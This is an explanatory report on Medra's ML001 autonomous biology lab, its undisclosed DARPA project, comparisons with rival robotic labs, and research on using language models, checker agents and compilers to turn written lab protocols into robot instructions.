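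The two kinds of data are not always easy to separate. Suppose a drug company's antibody test works only after an unusual mixing step that took weeks to find. The step is process knowledge, so Medra could apparently use it for a rival with a similar protein. A customer might accept this in exchange for benefiting from earlier customers' experience, or might not want to be the first customer. Core Memory does not describe the contract terms, including any that would keep one customer's process details from another.

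### What the robots could not do

In April the system could detect a missing plate but could not tell one colourless liquid from another. This is a serious limit in biology, where water, salt solutions and dissolved antibodies often look the same. The software has to infer what a container holds from its label or position, so it will misidentify the contents if someone puts in the wrong liquid.

Controls would catch some of these errors but not others. If plain salt solution replaced the glowing label in a binding test, the positive controls would give almost no signal, and the scientist would know that the run had failed. If someone swapped two of the antibodies under test, every control would look normal, and each antibody's results would be recorded under the other's name.

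Other laboratories also have trouble with clear materials. Acceleration Consortium's *Lab for AI and automation*, the web page of a robotics group at the University of Toronto, lists transparent, flexible and fragile labware among the things that robots struggle to perceive. A camera can at least find clear containers by their edges or labels, but it may be unable to tell apart two clear liquids in identical tubes.

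People also still loaded the supplies by hand, and this work grows with the number of experiments. The eight 384-well plates from the earlier example would need 96 racks of 96 tips if the arms added three liquids to every well and used a new tip each time. The mobile robot can carry those racks between benches, but a person has to unpack them first.

Medra mentioned neither limit in its June release, and no later account shows that it has removed them. Its advert for a Scientific Operations role at ML001 lists inventory, safety and making sure the lab is ready to run among the duties, so the company expected people to keep doing at least some of this work.

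### How big is ML001?

ML001 covers 38,000 square feet, more than nine times the area of Medra's previous lab. Core Memory's visitor saw the hundred arms in one room on the third floor, so the robots did not need the whole building at the opening.

A week later, Giguère writes of "hundreds of robots". That number may include other machines or planned ones, but Giguère does not explain it, and Robotiq has an interest in making the order look larger. The visitor's count is better evidence of how many robots were there in April.

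Medra says construction took 77 days, which is consistent with Giguère's figure of "under 90 days". Both figures must refer to fitting out an existing building, because Malone Méndez reported that a local investor had bought it in 2017. If the 77 days ended on the scheduled opening date of 21 April, the work began on 3 February.

### From 5% of instruments to 75%

Part of Medra's case for general-purpose arms is that its system could operate many more instruments than the 5% within reach of ordinary automation. In September 2025, Medra wrote that its platform automates "up to 70%" of the instruments scientists already use. In April 2026, Giguère described a system capable of operating more than 75% of them. Core Memory reported a more cautious claim from Lee, that Medra could raise the automated share of biotechnology tasks, rather than instruments, from 5% to 75% if it succeeds.

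The share of instruments that robots can use may differ from the share of tasks they can do. A protocol that needs ten instruments still needs a person if the robots can't use one of them. But if most of a laboratory's work uses a few common instruments, robots that can use those could do many of its tasks. None of the three accounts lists the instruments or explains where the percentages come from.

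The 5% figure is also ambiguous. Giguère writes that only about 5% of instruments *are* automated, while Core Memory writes that only about 5% *can* be. The automation engineers interviewed for *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* would accept the first claim much more readily than the second. Centrifuges and incubators made for robots already exist, and the engineers gave the impression that, with enough of these machines, they could automate nearly everything in an average wet lab. They usually don't because most protocols are run too few times to justify the effort.

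The essay illustrates this with an engineer who costs $100 an hour and takes 40 hours to set up a protocol. The set-up therefore costs $4,000, which is 40 cents a run over 10,000 runs but $80 a run over 50. At $80 a run, a person may as well do the work by hand. If Medra's software cut the set-up to one hour, it would cost only $2 a run over 50 runs. On this view, the main benefit of Medra's system would be cheaper set-up, and the share of instruments its arms can touch would matter less.

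Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, also thinks in terms of protocols, and expects a very long list of them to be automated one at a time, starting with the most valuable, with AI speeding this up. But Carroll finds that the unusual, small-scale projects at the end of the list have become harder to fund. A flexible robot has the clearest advantage over a dedicated machine on those projects.

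Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* independently supports the idea that connecting instruments is difficult. It reports that most laboratory and manufacturing devices cannot communicate with each other, and that setting up and integrating a facility's hardware usually takes weeks or months. Anthropic proposes a shared specification through which AI agents can operate devices directly. If manufacturers adopted it widely, Medra's arms would need to press fewer buttons, but something would still have to carry the plates and open the lids.

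Jason Kelly of Ginkgo, which sells automation as Medra and Robotiq do, gave a similar figure for spending on an August 2026 call with investors. He said that manual benches account for more than 95% of the $60 billion to $80 billion that drug companies spend on laboratory research each year. That would leave less than 5% for everything else, but this is a share of spending, so it is weak evidence of how many instruments a robot could operate.

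### Is it the largest autonomous lab in the United States?

Medra's claim about the lab's size grew stronger over time. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law reported that the company planned "one of the largest autonomous labs" in the country, and Lee used the same phrase in February. By June, Medra wrote that it had launched ML001 "as the largest autonomous lab in the U.S."

Its main rival for the title is Nebula, Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston. In August, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) called Nebula the largest autonomous lab in the world and said it had more than 100 robots. Nebula consists of carts that each hold a piece of equipment and a robot arm, and a track moves samples between them. According to the transcript of the Ginkgo Bioworks call, Ginkgo had 105 carts that month, after adding 50 in about three weeks.

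Medra may well have been ahead in April. Index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) puts Nebula at just over 50 devices before the expansion, about half the number of arms at ML001. By August the two were too close to rank using round numbers. A single company's count also depends on what it includes. In March, for example, Ginkgo Bioworks advertised remote access to more than 70 instruments.

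ML001 would have less floor space than Lila Sciences' new laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, if that laboratory opened as planned. Sacra's *Lila Sciences* describes a 200,000-square-foot site that was under construction in mid-2026 and due to open in the third quarter. *Lila Sciences at Alewife Park*, an announcement by IQHQ, a landlord in the same city, gives 244,000 square feet for a lease that may cover the same project. But area is a poor measure of a robotic lab, because a company that packs its machines more tightly can fit the same equipment into a smaller building. Kelly said that Nebula fits the equipment of a manual laboratory into about a third of the space. A planned federal laboratory, which SynBioBeta expects to open by 2030, would put 97 of Ginkgo's carts into 32,000 square feet, slightly less than the area of ML001.

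A customer would probably care more about how much work gets done. Kelly said that Nebula handles about 30 different protocols on an average day, or more than 100 runs counting repeats. Medra had five customers with experiments scheduled at the opening and gave no daily figure in June. Even a count of runs would favour short experiments, and neither company reported how many runs finished without a person stepping in.

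## What is DARPA funding?

Almost everything public about the DARPA project comes from Medra's June release. Medra wrote that the project will improve how its platform turns scientists' goals and written protocols into experiments that equipment can run without a person filling in gaps, and how the platform learns from the results.

Based on this description, DARPA is paying for a better tool rather than a particular discovery. For example, the software would have to work out any volume, time or temperature missing from another laboratory's protocol.

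Medra did not disclose the sum, the DARPA programme or office, the duration, the milestones or the biological subject. It did not say whether it holds the award itself or works under another contractor, and its release quotes nobody from DARPA. Medra also listed DARPA among the participants in its closed-beta projects at ML001, which could refer to this project or a separate one. Web searches found no DARPA statement about the work and no federal award record in Medra's name. A record may still exist in a database that search engines don't cover, or under another contractor's name.

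Other companies' DARPA awards are easier to trace. *OpenProtein.AI Selected to Build Next-Generation Protein Foundation Models Under DARPA Program* (2026) gives the protein-software company's programme and the month its award began. HigherGov's *HR0011269E023*, an entry in a database of government contracts, shows that DARPA awarded Abram Scientific up to $1,999,977 in October 2025 for two years' work on a handheld blood-clotting test. Similar details about Medra's award would let outsiders judge how large DARPA's commitment is.

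### What DARPA's support can mean

DARPA can show interest in a technology in several ways, which reflect very different levels of confidence in a company. The weakest is a request for information, in which the agency asks outsiders what they know before it decides whether to spend anything. Respondents receive no contract, and DARPA's interest in the question does not imply an endorsement of anyone who answers it. In one 2026 request, about purifying large molecules, DARPA wrote only that responses "may be used to inform the development of a new program".

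A small exploratory award pays a team to find out whether an idea is feasible. DARPA's *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021) contrasts the agency's AI Exploration projects, which last about 18 months, with its typical four-year programmes. One AI Exploration project, on software that extracts knowledge for scientific models, led to a new programme. Such an award means that reviewers thought an idea deserved a limited test, though they may have seen little evidence that it works.

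A full programme is a much larger commitment. DARPA sets a goal, usually hires several teams to pursue it, and measures their progress over years. Selection for a programme is stronger evidence of a company's standing than a small award is, but it doesn't certify a product. The agency looks for projects that could change a field and accepts that many will fail.

"DARPA-funded" could describe either a small award or part of a programme. Medra's headline uses the word "collaboration", which a company could also use for either.

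### The AI BTO awards

DARPA's Biological Technologies Office was already looking for work on autonomous labs in September 2024, when it opened a call named AI BTO. In its *Strategic Catalyst Announcement for AI BTO* (2024), the office asked for new datasets or demonstrations of AI in five areas. In one area, autonomous science, it wanted methods that would generate and curate at least a thousand times more data than standard techniques, and ideally a million times more.

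A laboratory that measures 500 samples a week would have to measure 500,000 to meet the lower target in this way. Running its instruments through nights and weekends would increase output only about fourfold. It would also need many more machines, or a method that gets far more data from each experiment, such as the Cambridge technique that tests antibodies in parallel on a DNA-sequencing machine.

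Applicants sent in a paper of up to five pages, and DARPA invited 77 of them to present their ideas in Washington in December 2024. DARPA made 42 awards at the event (DARPA, 2024). Each was worth $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000, totaling $6.3 million, an average of $150,000. The money covered costs but no profit, and the projects could last up to six months. Companies kept their intellectual property but had to give DARPA their data, including negative results. There were limits on how the government could use that data.

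Medra is not on the published list of winners. The four winners in autonomous science were Aptima, Avery Digital Data, Cerillo and Pangio Biosystems. The dates don't fit well either, since a six-month project that began in December 2024 would have ended a year before Medra's announcement. DARPA kept the option of extending the awards but had not planned a specific follow-on.

The AI BTO maximum of $300,000 is less than half a percent of the $63 million Medra had raised by December 2025, so an award of similar size would matter little to the company's finances. The award could still give Medra a demanding first government customer and DARPA a cheap way to test the software.

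### The request issued the day before Medra's launch

On 23 June 2026, the Biological Technologies Office issued a request for information, DARPA-SN-26-96, on autonomous science in biology. These details come from *DARPA Seeks Input on Advancing Autonomous Science for Biological Applications RFI*, a summary by Apadula and Levin of EverGlade, a consultancy that helps companies apply for federal funding. DARPA's official text does not appear in web searches.

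DARPA wanted to know about five subjects:

- the current state of the technology, including measures of success such as throughput, reproducibility, continuous running time and cost per assay
- the bottlenecks that make it hard to develop new automated workflows, or to exchange data and protocols between laboratories
- problems of national interest that autonomous labs could solve and conventional methods could not
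- the safety and security of autonomous labs
- ways for people and AI agents to work together, and how to measure whether the combination does better than either alone

Responses were due by 22 July and were limited to three pages of technical content. The question about bottlenecks overlaps most with Medra's project, because a protocol that software can translate reliably should be easier to exchange. Medra could also have used results from ML001 to answer the question about the state of the technology, though its June release included no figures for throughput, reproducibility or cost per assay.

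The third subject suggests that DARPA was still looking for a strong reason to use autonomous labs. Apadula and Levin write that the field has advanced quickly, but that researchers are still looking for applications with "unique advantages over conventional methods". A faster version of an ordinary binding test might not offer such an advantage, since more technicians could do the same work.

No source connects this request with Medra's announcement a day later. The request can't have funded Medra, because it offered no money and responses weren't due for another month. DARPA may have drawn on early experience with Medra when writing the request, or the timing may be a coincidence.

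The subject of Medra's project doesn't show which DARPA office is paying, either. The Biological Technologies Office is an obvious candidate, but the Defense Sciences Office has a related interest. In a call published on 7 April, DARPA (2026) sought research on the mathematics needed to understand and speed up scientific discovery by autonomous agents. DARPA has also asked for closed-loop automation of cell culture, because learning to grow cells from an unfamiliar species can take years of trial and error. This is similar to the assay development problem that Medra wants to solve.

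### Synergistic Discovery and Design

DARPA has already paid for software that turns written protocols into robotic experiments. In November 2016, it announced Synergistic Discovery and Design (SD2), a programme for fields in which scientists lack complete models (DARPA, 2016). Aircraft designers can test a wing in a detailed simulation before anyone builds it, but biologists who add genes to a yeast cell have no simulation as good because the cell contains too many interacting parts.

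The programme aimed to find useful models in very large collections of experimental data and use them to improve designs. More than 20 organisations took part, according to *Collaborative methods to enhance reproducibility and accelerate discovery* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2022). Some designed experiments, others ran them or analysed the data, and another group studied how well everyone worked together. The teams worked on designed proteins, genetic circuits in yeast and bacteria, and perovskite crystals. DARPA's *SD2* page now lists the programme as complete.

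One award went to Ginkgo, now Medra's rival, and Transcriptic, a robotic laboratory that later became Strateos. According to Strateos' *Transcriptic and Ginkgo Bioworks Selected By DARPA To Accelerate Biological Design*, the award was worth $9.5 million and the Information Innovation Office managed it. The companies planned to combine machine learning, closed-loop biology and automated protocols, so DARPA was familiar with Medra's basic idea well before Medra existed.

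*Highly-automated, high-throughput replication of yeast-based logic circuit design assessments* (Goldman, Moseley and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system worked. Scientists described an experiment in a Google document, using ordinary language in a fixed format. One program turned the document into a structured request, and another sent the request to Strateos' laboratory, where robots carried it out. The measurements then went automatically to a computing centre in Texas for analysis.

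The researchers used this system to repeat an earlier study of yeast cells that act as logic gates, the basic components of a computer. Each strain had two built-in inputs that were supposed to determine whether it glowed. A NOR gate, for example, should glow only when both inputs are off. The robots completed six to nine runs a week with 93 samples in each, for a weekly total of 558 to 837 samples.

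They produced about 100 times as much data on the cells' glow as the original study, and the results largely agreed with it. The extra data showed differences between samples of the same strain that were not obvious in the original study. This is good evidence that a remote robotic laboratory can repeat a published experiment on a large scale, although the people who reported the result had also built the system. AI BTO later requested an increase in data at least ten times as large.

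Medra's project would have to go further than SD2. Goldman and colleagues ran variations on one protocol, in which they could change the strain, temperature, growth time, growth medium and starting cell density. People had prepared that protocol for automation and later revised it to make it easier to reproduce. They also had to interpret the original paper, which called for a "saturated" yeast culture without giving its density.

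Medra wants its software to accept ordinary protocols and fill in such gaps for many kinds of experiment. If scientists first had to rewrite each protocol in a fixed format, much of the advance over SD2 would disappear. A convincing test would use protocols the software had never seen, from laboratories that did not write them for robots.

### ARPA-H's larger programme

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the US health department, is working on a similar problem. In May 2026 it launched the Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR), a five-year programme that ARPA-H hopes will make biological discovery at least ten times faster. Teams must combine models of disease, AI that proposes experiments, a shared way of writing protocols and a network of laboratories to run the experiments.

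ARPA-H's *Appendix A*, the programme's technical description, divides a protocol into four layers. For an antibody test, the first layer would state the goal and how reliable the answer must be. The second would list standard steps, such as dispensing and washing, with checks and retries. The third, for calibration, would make readings from different instruments comparable. The fourth would hold the commands for a particular plate washer, so a laboratory with a different washer could change only that layer without rewriting the experiment.

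The description also shows how much detail a full programme can make public. In the first 18 months, two laboratories on the same team must run the same experiment and agree at least 85% of the time. By the end of the programme, laboratories must run at least half of their procedures automatically and resolve, without help, at least 70% of the exceptions that would normally need a person. ARPA-H will pay independent organisations to check the work, and teams must meet the agreed targets to continue to the next phase. Medra's project may have similar targets, but neither Medra nor DARPA has published any.

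Medra promises experiments with "minimal human intervention". By comparison, ARPA-H's final targets still leave up to half of the procedures and 30% of the exceptions to people after five years of work. ARPA-H set these targets as minimums for a varied network of laboratories, so a single well-equipped laboratory should be able to exceed them.

Under IGoR, ARPA-H also wants any qualified laboratory to be able to carry out the same experiment, whereas Medra described a project inside ML001. A protocol that works with Medra's arms and cameras could be of little use to other laboratories. ARPA-H will not fund closed protocol systems that prevent data sharing, although it allows companies to keep some data and processes private. This restriction could affect Medra, which retains the process knowledge gained from its customers' experiments.

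The two approaches also differ on human control. ARPA-H rules out systems that order experiments or commit laboratory time without a researcher's approval. In the version of Medra's software that Core Memory saw in April, approval of a revised protocol was optional. Medra could presumably require approval for IGoR work, since the software already had that option.

Medra has sought partners for the programme through ARPA-H's *IGoR Teaming Profiles*, a public directory for possible applicants. The company offers to work on the AI and protocol parts and asks for partners with disease models and biological platforms. Lila Sciences also has an entry. Any interested organisation can submit a profile, and ARPA-H states that it does not endorse or evaluate them, so Medra's entry shows only that it wanted to take part.

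## Why is it hard to turn a written protocol into instructions for a robot?

Medra's DARPA project depends on software that can read a protocol written for people and work out what a machine should do. This is difficult because scientists leave a lot out when they write for each other. For example, a protocol might contain this line:

*Dilute the antibody 1:100, mix gently, incubate at room temperature, add to the plate in triplicate.*

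A trained technician could start work straight away. A robot needs something more like this:

1. Fit a new tip and move 198 microlitres (µL, millionths of a litre) of buffer, a salt solution that keeps the antibody stable, into an empty tube.
2. Fit a smaller tip and add 2 µL of the antibody stock.
3. Draw up 100 µL of the mixture and release it slowly, five times.
4. Leave the tube at 22 °C for 30 minutes.
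5. Move 50 µL into each of the wells B2, B3 and B4.

Two microlitres in a total of 200 µL is a 1:100 dilution. The three wells take 150 µL, leaving 50 µL. This surplus is useful because some liquid sticks to the tube and tips, and a pipette draws in air if the liquid runs out.

The original line gives only the ratio and the number of wells. Whoever translates it has to choose everything else.

| Words in the protocol | What the robot still needs |
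|---|---|
| Dilute the antibody 1:100 | Which stock tube, which buffer, how much to make, which tips |
| Mix gently | Whether to pipette, shake or turn the tube over; how fast; how many times |
| Incubate at room temperature | The temperature, the time, whether to cover the sample, whether it should be in the tube or on the plate |
| Add to the plate in triplicate | Where the plate sits, which wells to use, how much goes in each, whether to change tips between wells |

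Even the 1:100 ratio is ambiguous. Most biologists take it to mean one part antibody in 100 total parts, but some take it to mean one part antibody plus 100 parts buffer. The second reading gives a solution about 1% weaker, which hardly matters. With a 1:2 dilution, however, it would make the antibody a third of the solution instead of half.

"Triplicate" could mean three wells filled from one tube, as in the steps above, or three separate dilutions. Suppose the pipette happens to deliver 2.4 µL of antibody instead of 2. With one tube, all three wells will be 20% too strong, and their results will match so closely that nobody suspects a problem. Three separate dilutions would probably expose the error, but they use three times as much antibody.

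The incubation step causes the most trouble. It is written before the transfer to the plate, so a robot following the wording literally would incubate the antibody in its tube. But in a binding test, the antibody needs time with the target on the plate. A technician would probably realise this and swap the last two steps.

### Four kinds of failure

A missing value, such as the speed for "mix gently", is the easiest problem to detect. If the robot's software has a required field for speed, the field will be empty, and the software can prompt someone for the value, look it up or fill in a guess. A guess is risky because it looks the same in the finished instructions as a speed that a scientist chose.

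Hidden assumptions are hard to spot because they don't leave a field empty. The example assumes that someone has already attached the target to the plate and coated the bare plastic with an unrelated protein, so that antibodies don't stick to it. A technician in the same lab would know this. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes one way to recover this unwritten knowledge, using an agent that compares written protocols with video and speech from the bench.

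Sometimes the instructions are complete but the equipment can't carry them out. Suppose a protocol calls for a 1:100 dilution using 2 µL of stock, but the robot's pipette can't reliably measure less than 5 µL. The robot could add 5 µL of stock to 495 µL of buffer instead, or dilute in two stages, adding 5 µL of stock to 45 µL of buffer and then 20 µL of that mixture to 180 µL of fresh buffer. Both methods give the right dilution, but they need 5 µL of stock, so neither works if the customer sent only 4 µL.

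The worst failures happen when instructions run without errors but test the wrong thing. If the robot incubates the antibody in the tube instead of on the plate, then adds it to the plate and washes the plate a minute later, the log will still show a successful run. The weak signal will make it look as if the antibody doesn't bind, and a scientist could reject a good drug candidate.

### Languages for protocols

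One solution is to write protocols as computer programs instead of in ordinary language. Ananthanarayanan and Thies (2010) proposed this in *Biocoder*, arguing that published protocols are often ambiguous and incomplete. Their software could turn a program back into readable English. They wrote more than 65 protocols this way, and a biologist successfully carried out the most complex one with nothing else to refer to.

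Autoprotocol, a later language, describes an experiment as a sequence of standard instructions such as "incubate" and "spin". It is precise but rigid. According to *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023), each operation has to name a fixed location. Adding antibody in triplicate therefore takes three entries, one for each well, and an operation on a whole 96-well plate takes 96. A scientist also can't write "continue with every well that glows", because nobody knows in advance which wells will glow.

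Chemists have had more success with XDL, a language with commands such as Add, Stir and Filter. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes a program called the Chempiler, which translates these commands into instructions for the equipment in a particular laboratory, so a chemist can write "stir" without knowing the model of the stirrer. But XDL relies on rules that experts wrote by hand to check whether a procedure is complete and consistent. Genetics, medicine and other fields would each have to repeat that work, according to *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* (2024).

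Bartley and colleagues propose a language called LabOP. It grew out of DARPA's earlier SD2 programme, in which laboratories with different robots struggled to share protocols. LabOP describes an experiment in general terms and then produces either written instructions for a person or code for a robot. For example, "three wells" can be a setting that each laboratory fills in for its own plates.

New languages continue to appear, such as *Culsma* in 2026, which is also meant to be readable by scientists and executable by machines. A shared language would make protocols easier to move between laboratories only if those laboratories adopted it. Even then, the scientist writing a protocol would have to know any details the language required, such as which mixing speed is gentle enough.

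### Letting a language model write the code

Most scientists don't want to learn a programming language for protocols, so researchers have turned to language models to write the code. The simplest approach is to give a model the protocol and ask for robot commands. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a more restricted approach, in which GPT-5 only organised the protocol into clear steps and a conventional program with fixed rules produced the commands. The restricted approach was faster and more accurate. When GPT-5 wrote the commands itself, it broke rules about tips and positions and put some steps in the wrong order.

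Ten leading models showed a similar weakness on *BioProBench*, a collection of 27,000 human-written protocols with more than 550,000 test questions. They understood general scientific text but often failed at precise, step-by-step reasoning. Developers therefore usually check a model's output before it reaches the robot. When GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's laboratory, for instance, OpenAI used software to reject "paper experiments", which look plausible in writing but can't be carried out by a robot.

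*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes such a check in the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), software that schedules and runs the instruments in an automated laboratory. An agent starts with a list of the laboratory's devices, the tasks they can perform and the limits on each setting. It then writes the protocol as a network of tasks that shows which must finish before others can begin. EOS checks that every device exists, that the values have the right units and are within the allowed ranges, and that no two tasks are waiting for each other. It returns all the errors together, and the agent corrects them and tries again.

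If the laboratory listed the pipette's minimum as 5 µL, this check would catch the 2 µL transfer in the dilution example. It would miss the incubation in the wrong place, because both a tube and a plate can sit at room temperature.

Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the agent got 97% of protocols right at the first attempt. It made 65 attempts at four colour-mixing requests in a simulated laboratory, and 63 succeeded. One failed because a line was missing from a piece of Python code, which EOS doesn't check. The other failed because the agent mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. EOS had little to do with the high success rate, because the model was usually right without help. The agent needed an average of only 0.1 corrections in the 35 attempts for which the researchers give details.

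The agent did less well on a longer request, to find the best conditions for crystallising a drug compound. The original laboratory process aimed for high yield, high purity and good removal of impurities, but the agent's first protocol aimed only for yield. It would have run and found good conditions for the wrong goal. The request hadn't mentioned any goals, and when the researchers gave the agent a way to ask questions, it asked about the goals before writing the protocol.

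Asking the scientist is probably the best remedy for an ambiguous protocol, but an agent can't ask about everything. The EOS agent can ask up to ten questions, and the dilution line alone leaves about fifteen choices open, so a useful agent has to pick out the ones that matter. In another test, the EOS agent had to weigh a vial, and Angelopoulos and colleagues counted all ten of its protocols as correct. Yet they note that it assumed the balance didn't need zeroing, and they call such protocols "structurally valid but semantically imprecise". If an empty balance reads 0.5 mg, every weight will be 0.5 mg too high.

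### Adding a second agent to check the first

Checking devices and ranges doesn't show whether the instructions match the original protocol. That requires comparing the two. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review of similar systems in chemistry, describes a change in the field's main question, from whether a language model can operate a robot to whether the whole system can catch mistakes before they reach an experiment.

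The system that Choi and colleagues built at the Korea Institute of Machinery and Materials has three stages. First, a language model called the parser separates the protocol into steps for a person and steps for the machine, and extracts the volumes, times and temperatures. Next, a program with fixed rules turns the machine's steps into commands. Finally, a second language model checks the commands against the original protocol for wrong values and missing or misordered steps. If it finds a problem, it sends an explanation back to the parser, which gets up to three attempts in total.

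The fixed rules supply details that a written protocol leaves out. An instruction to wash a plate four times becomes 34 commands, and "Incubate at room temperature for 2 hours" becomes 7,200 seconds at 20 °C. This makes every run consistent, but 20 °C is an assumption, and a device that can heat but not cool couldn't maintain it in a 24 °C room. Under the same rules, adding diluted antibody to three wells would take nine commands: select a single pipette channel, fit a tip, draw up and dispense three times, and eject the tip.

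But the robot would do only part of the dilution example. The system assigns a person to prepare the reagents and dilute the samples, and that person also has to specify what goes in each well. This is a reasonable way to avoid mistakes, but it leaves out some of the hardest parts of the translation.

Choi and colleagues tested seven parsers and three checkers on 30 protocols for binding tests from commercial kit manuals. Their accuracy score counts correct values and commands and subtracts points for invented ones. GPT-5 scored 0.998 alone, which left almost nothing to correct, and 1.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker. But companies write kit manuals for strangers to follow, and a laboratory's own protocols are likely to leave out more.

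The checker helped weaker parsers more. With Claude checking, GPT-4.1-mini improved from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. When GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick did the checking, no parser improved, even if the parser was a different model from the checker. Choi and colleagues say these checkers approved translations too readily. But the checkers also rejected many of the smaller models' translations three times in a row, so their feedback must have been unhelpful too.

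Even Claude approved bad translations. The weakest parser, GPT-4.1-nano, had an accuracy of about 0.13 after its corrections, yet Claude approved about 40% of its protocols. If that accuracy is an average over all 30 protocols, the approved ones averaged at most about 0.33, and only if all the others scored zero. A second model's approval is therefore weak evidence that a translation is accurate when the first model is poor.

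A real experiment in the same study shows that a check on commands can miss problems. The robot used a colour-changing dye to measure the protein in five samples of serum (the liquid part of blood). It also measured five standards, whose known concentrations, from 5 to 25 µg/mL, let scientists convert colour readings into concentrations. The translation passed the check the first time, and the robot completed the run. Choi and colleagues reported concentrations of 2.2 to 4.5 µg/mL for the samples, but the samples' colour readings fall between those of the 10 and 15 µg/mL standards.

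Fitting a straight line through the five standards, as the study describes, gives concentrations of about 13 to 16 µg/mL. Each published concentration is about 11.2 µg/mL lower. A constant gap like this could arise if someone subtracted different background readings from the samples and the standards, but the study doesn't explain it. The ranking of the samples would stay the same, but the concentrations would be wrong by a factor of three or more. The problem arose in the numbers, after the second agent had checked the robot's commands.

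### AutoLabs and the limits of review

AutoLabs, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), divides the work among more agents. It writes instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats and stirs chemicals. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), setting up a new experiment on this robot can take weeks because a scientist who understands the chemistry and an engineer who understands the machine have to explain their parts to each other.

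*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor agent that talks to the scientist and passes work to five other agents. These clarify the request, calculate the amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add steps such as heating, and write out the procedure. The system then reviews its own work, and conventional code turns the result into a file for the robot. The researchers tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, running each version ten times, and compared the results with human-written procedures.

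They scored the steps with F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary steps. The best versions scored above 0.89 on the difficult experiments. For example, if the correct procedure has 15 steps and the system writes 16, of which 14 match, then one step is missing and two are unnecessary. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of steps in both lists, or 28/31, which is about 0.90. The score is the same whether the missing step is trivial or essential.

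The choice of model mattered most for the amounts. On complex experiments, versions that used o3-mini, a model trained to reason through problems, made errors over 85% smaller than versions that used GPT-4o. One experiment called for a chemical supplied as a 1% solution. A 500 µL vial at 0.4% needs 2 µL of the pure chemical, or 200 µL of the solution. The versions without reasoning treated the solution as pure, and adding only 2 µL of it would give a hundredth of the intended concentration. Two microlitres is an ordinary volume, so a check on units and ranges would not have caught the error. Both models were already old when the study came out, and newer ones would probably make this mistake less often.

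Panapitiya and colleagues also deliberately left some settings out of the instructions. Whenever the system asked a question in the automated tests, they told it to use its best judgement. If the instructions mentioned shaking but gave no speed, the system usually included the step but often chose a different speed from the expert's. If the instructions didn't mention cooling the samples after heating, it left out that step about half the time. It rarely omitted a setting that the instructions stated or got it wrong, so clearer instructions would have prevented many of the errors.

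The system could review its work by going through a list of specific checks, such as units and waiting times, or by looking for any mistake at all. The list was better for getting the steps right, while the open-ended review was better for the amounts, reducing the error by 37% in the simplest version and by more than half in the others. But the open-ended review always used a reasoning model, so the gain may have come from the model rather than the style of review.

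Human review also helped, but it wasn't reliable. An engineer who knew the robot well corrected many errors but missed absent stirring commands and vial caps that the system had assigned to the wrong plate. Only one expert took part, so this may not be typical. Three people without chemistry experience also tried the system. On the easier experiments, it produced worse procedures when they answered its questions than when it was told to use its own judgement.

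The fifth experiment was meant to track a reaction by taking samples at six times between 15 and 150 minutes. AutoLabs planned a timer for each vial, then added a delay that made the timers useless. The robot could have followed these instructions without error, but the samples would not have shown the reaction at those times. The expert noticed the delay and had it removed.

In the AutoLabs study, with the expert's help, the robot's software accepted all five procedures and ran them in a simulation. The researchers ran only the two simplest on the real robot. These results don't fully support the statement in PNNL's press release that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully "in every instance".

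### Compilers that reject impossible steps

A compiler is a program that turns code into a form a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. On 23 June 2026, Bota Biosciences (2026), a company that uses AI and robots for biological manufacturing, announced BPL, a language that applies this idea to protocols. According to the preprint about it, *Towards autonomous biology*, every quantity in BPL must have a unit, and every reagent a physical form, such as solid or liquid. The compiler also tracks the state of each container.

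In the dilution example, such a compiler would calculate that the tube holds 200 µL after the second step. If somebody changed the volume per well from 50 to 75 µL, the three wells would need 225 µL, and the compiler would reject the protocol before the robot moved. Checking each transfer separately would miss this error, since any ordinary pipette can move 75 µL. But if the protocol specified a 1:100 dilution, the compiler would still accept 20 µL of antibody in 180 µL of buffer, because that is a valid way to make a 1:10 dilution. A second agent that read the original protocol would have a good chance of spotting that mistake, so the two methods work well together.

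Neither method accounts for how the bench is arranged. A compiler that tracks liquids can't check whether an arm will hit the plate washer, so a simulation like Medra's is useful for that.

Scientists don't have to write BPL themselves, because a language model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) translates ordinary protocols into it. The compiler lists the errors, and the model tries again until the compiler accepts the result. In the process, the model may invent a value that the protocol leaves out. For example, if the compiler requires a mixing speed, it will accept any plausible one. A scientist can see the speed in the code and question it, but the compiler can't check whether it is right for that antibody.

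The team tested the system on 300 papers from *Nature Protocols*, a journal that publishes detailed laboratory methods, and it scored 95.1 for fidelity to the originals. Bota says this was the score on the first attempt and that it rose to 98.6% after two rounds of feedback, but the preprint presents 95.1 as the overall score of a process that already includes repairs. Comparing a translation with the original also can't show whether the system fills in missing details appropriately. Bota's example of a vague instruction, "resuspend in an appropriate volume", gives no volume against which to check the one the system chooses.

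In laboratory tests, the team used a single BPL protocol both by hand and with the help of a pipetting robot to make samples that produce a fluorescent protein. They also used BPL to transfer a chemical analysis from one type of instrument to a faster one. These tests suggest that BPL can describe an experiment without tying it to one machine, although the team that ran them also developed the language.

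### Finding out which step mattered

A correct translation is enough to get an experiment through its first run, but Medra's DARPA project is supposed to produce experiments that can be "measured, learned from, and improved over time". That requires the software to connect a result with the step that caused it, and the protocol alone doesn't contain enough information to do so.

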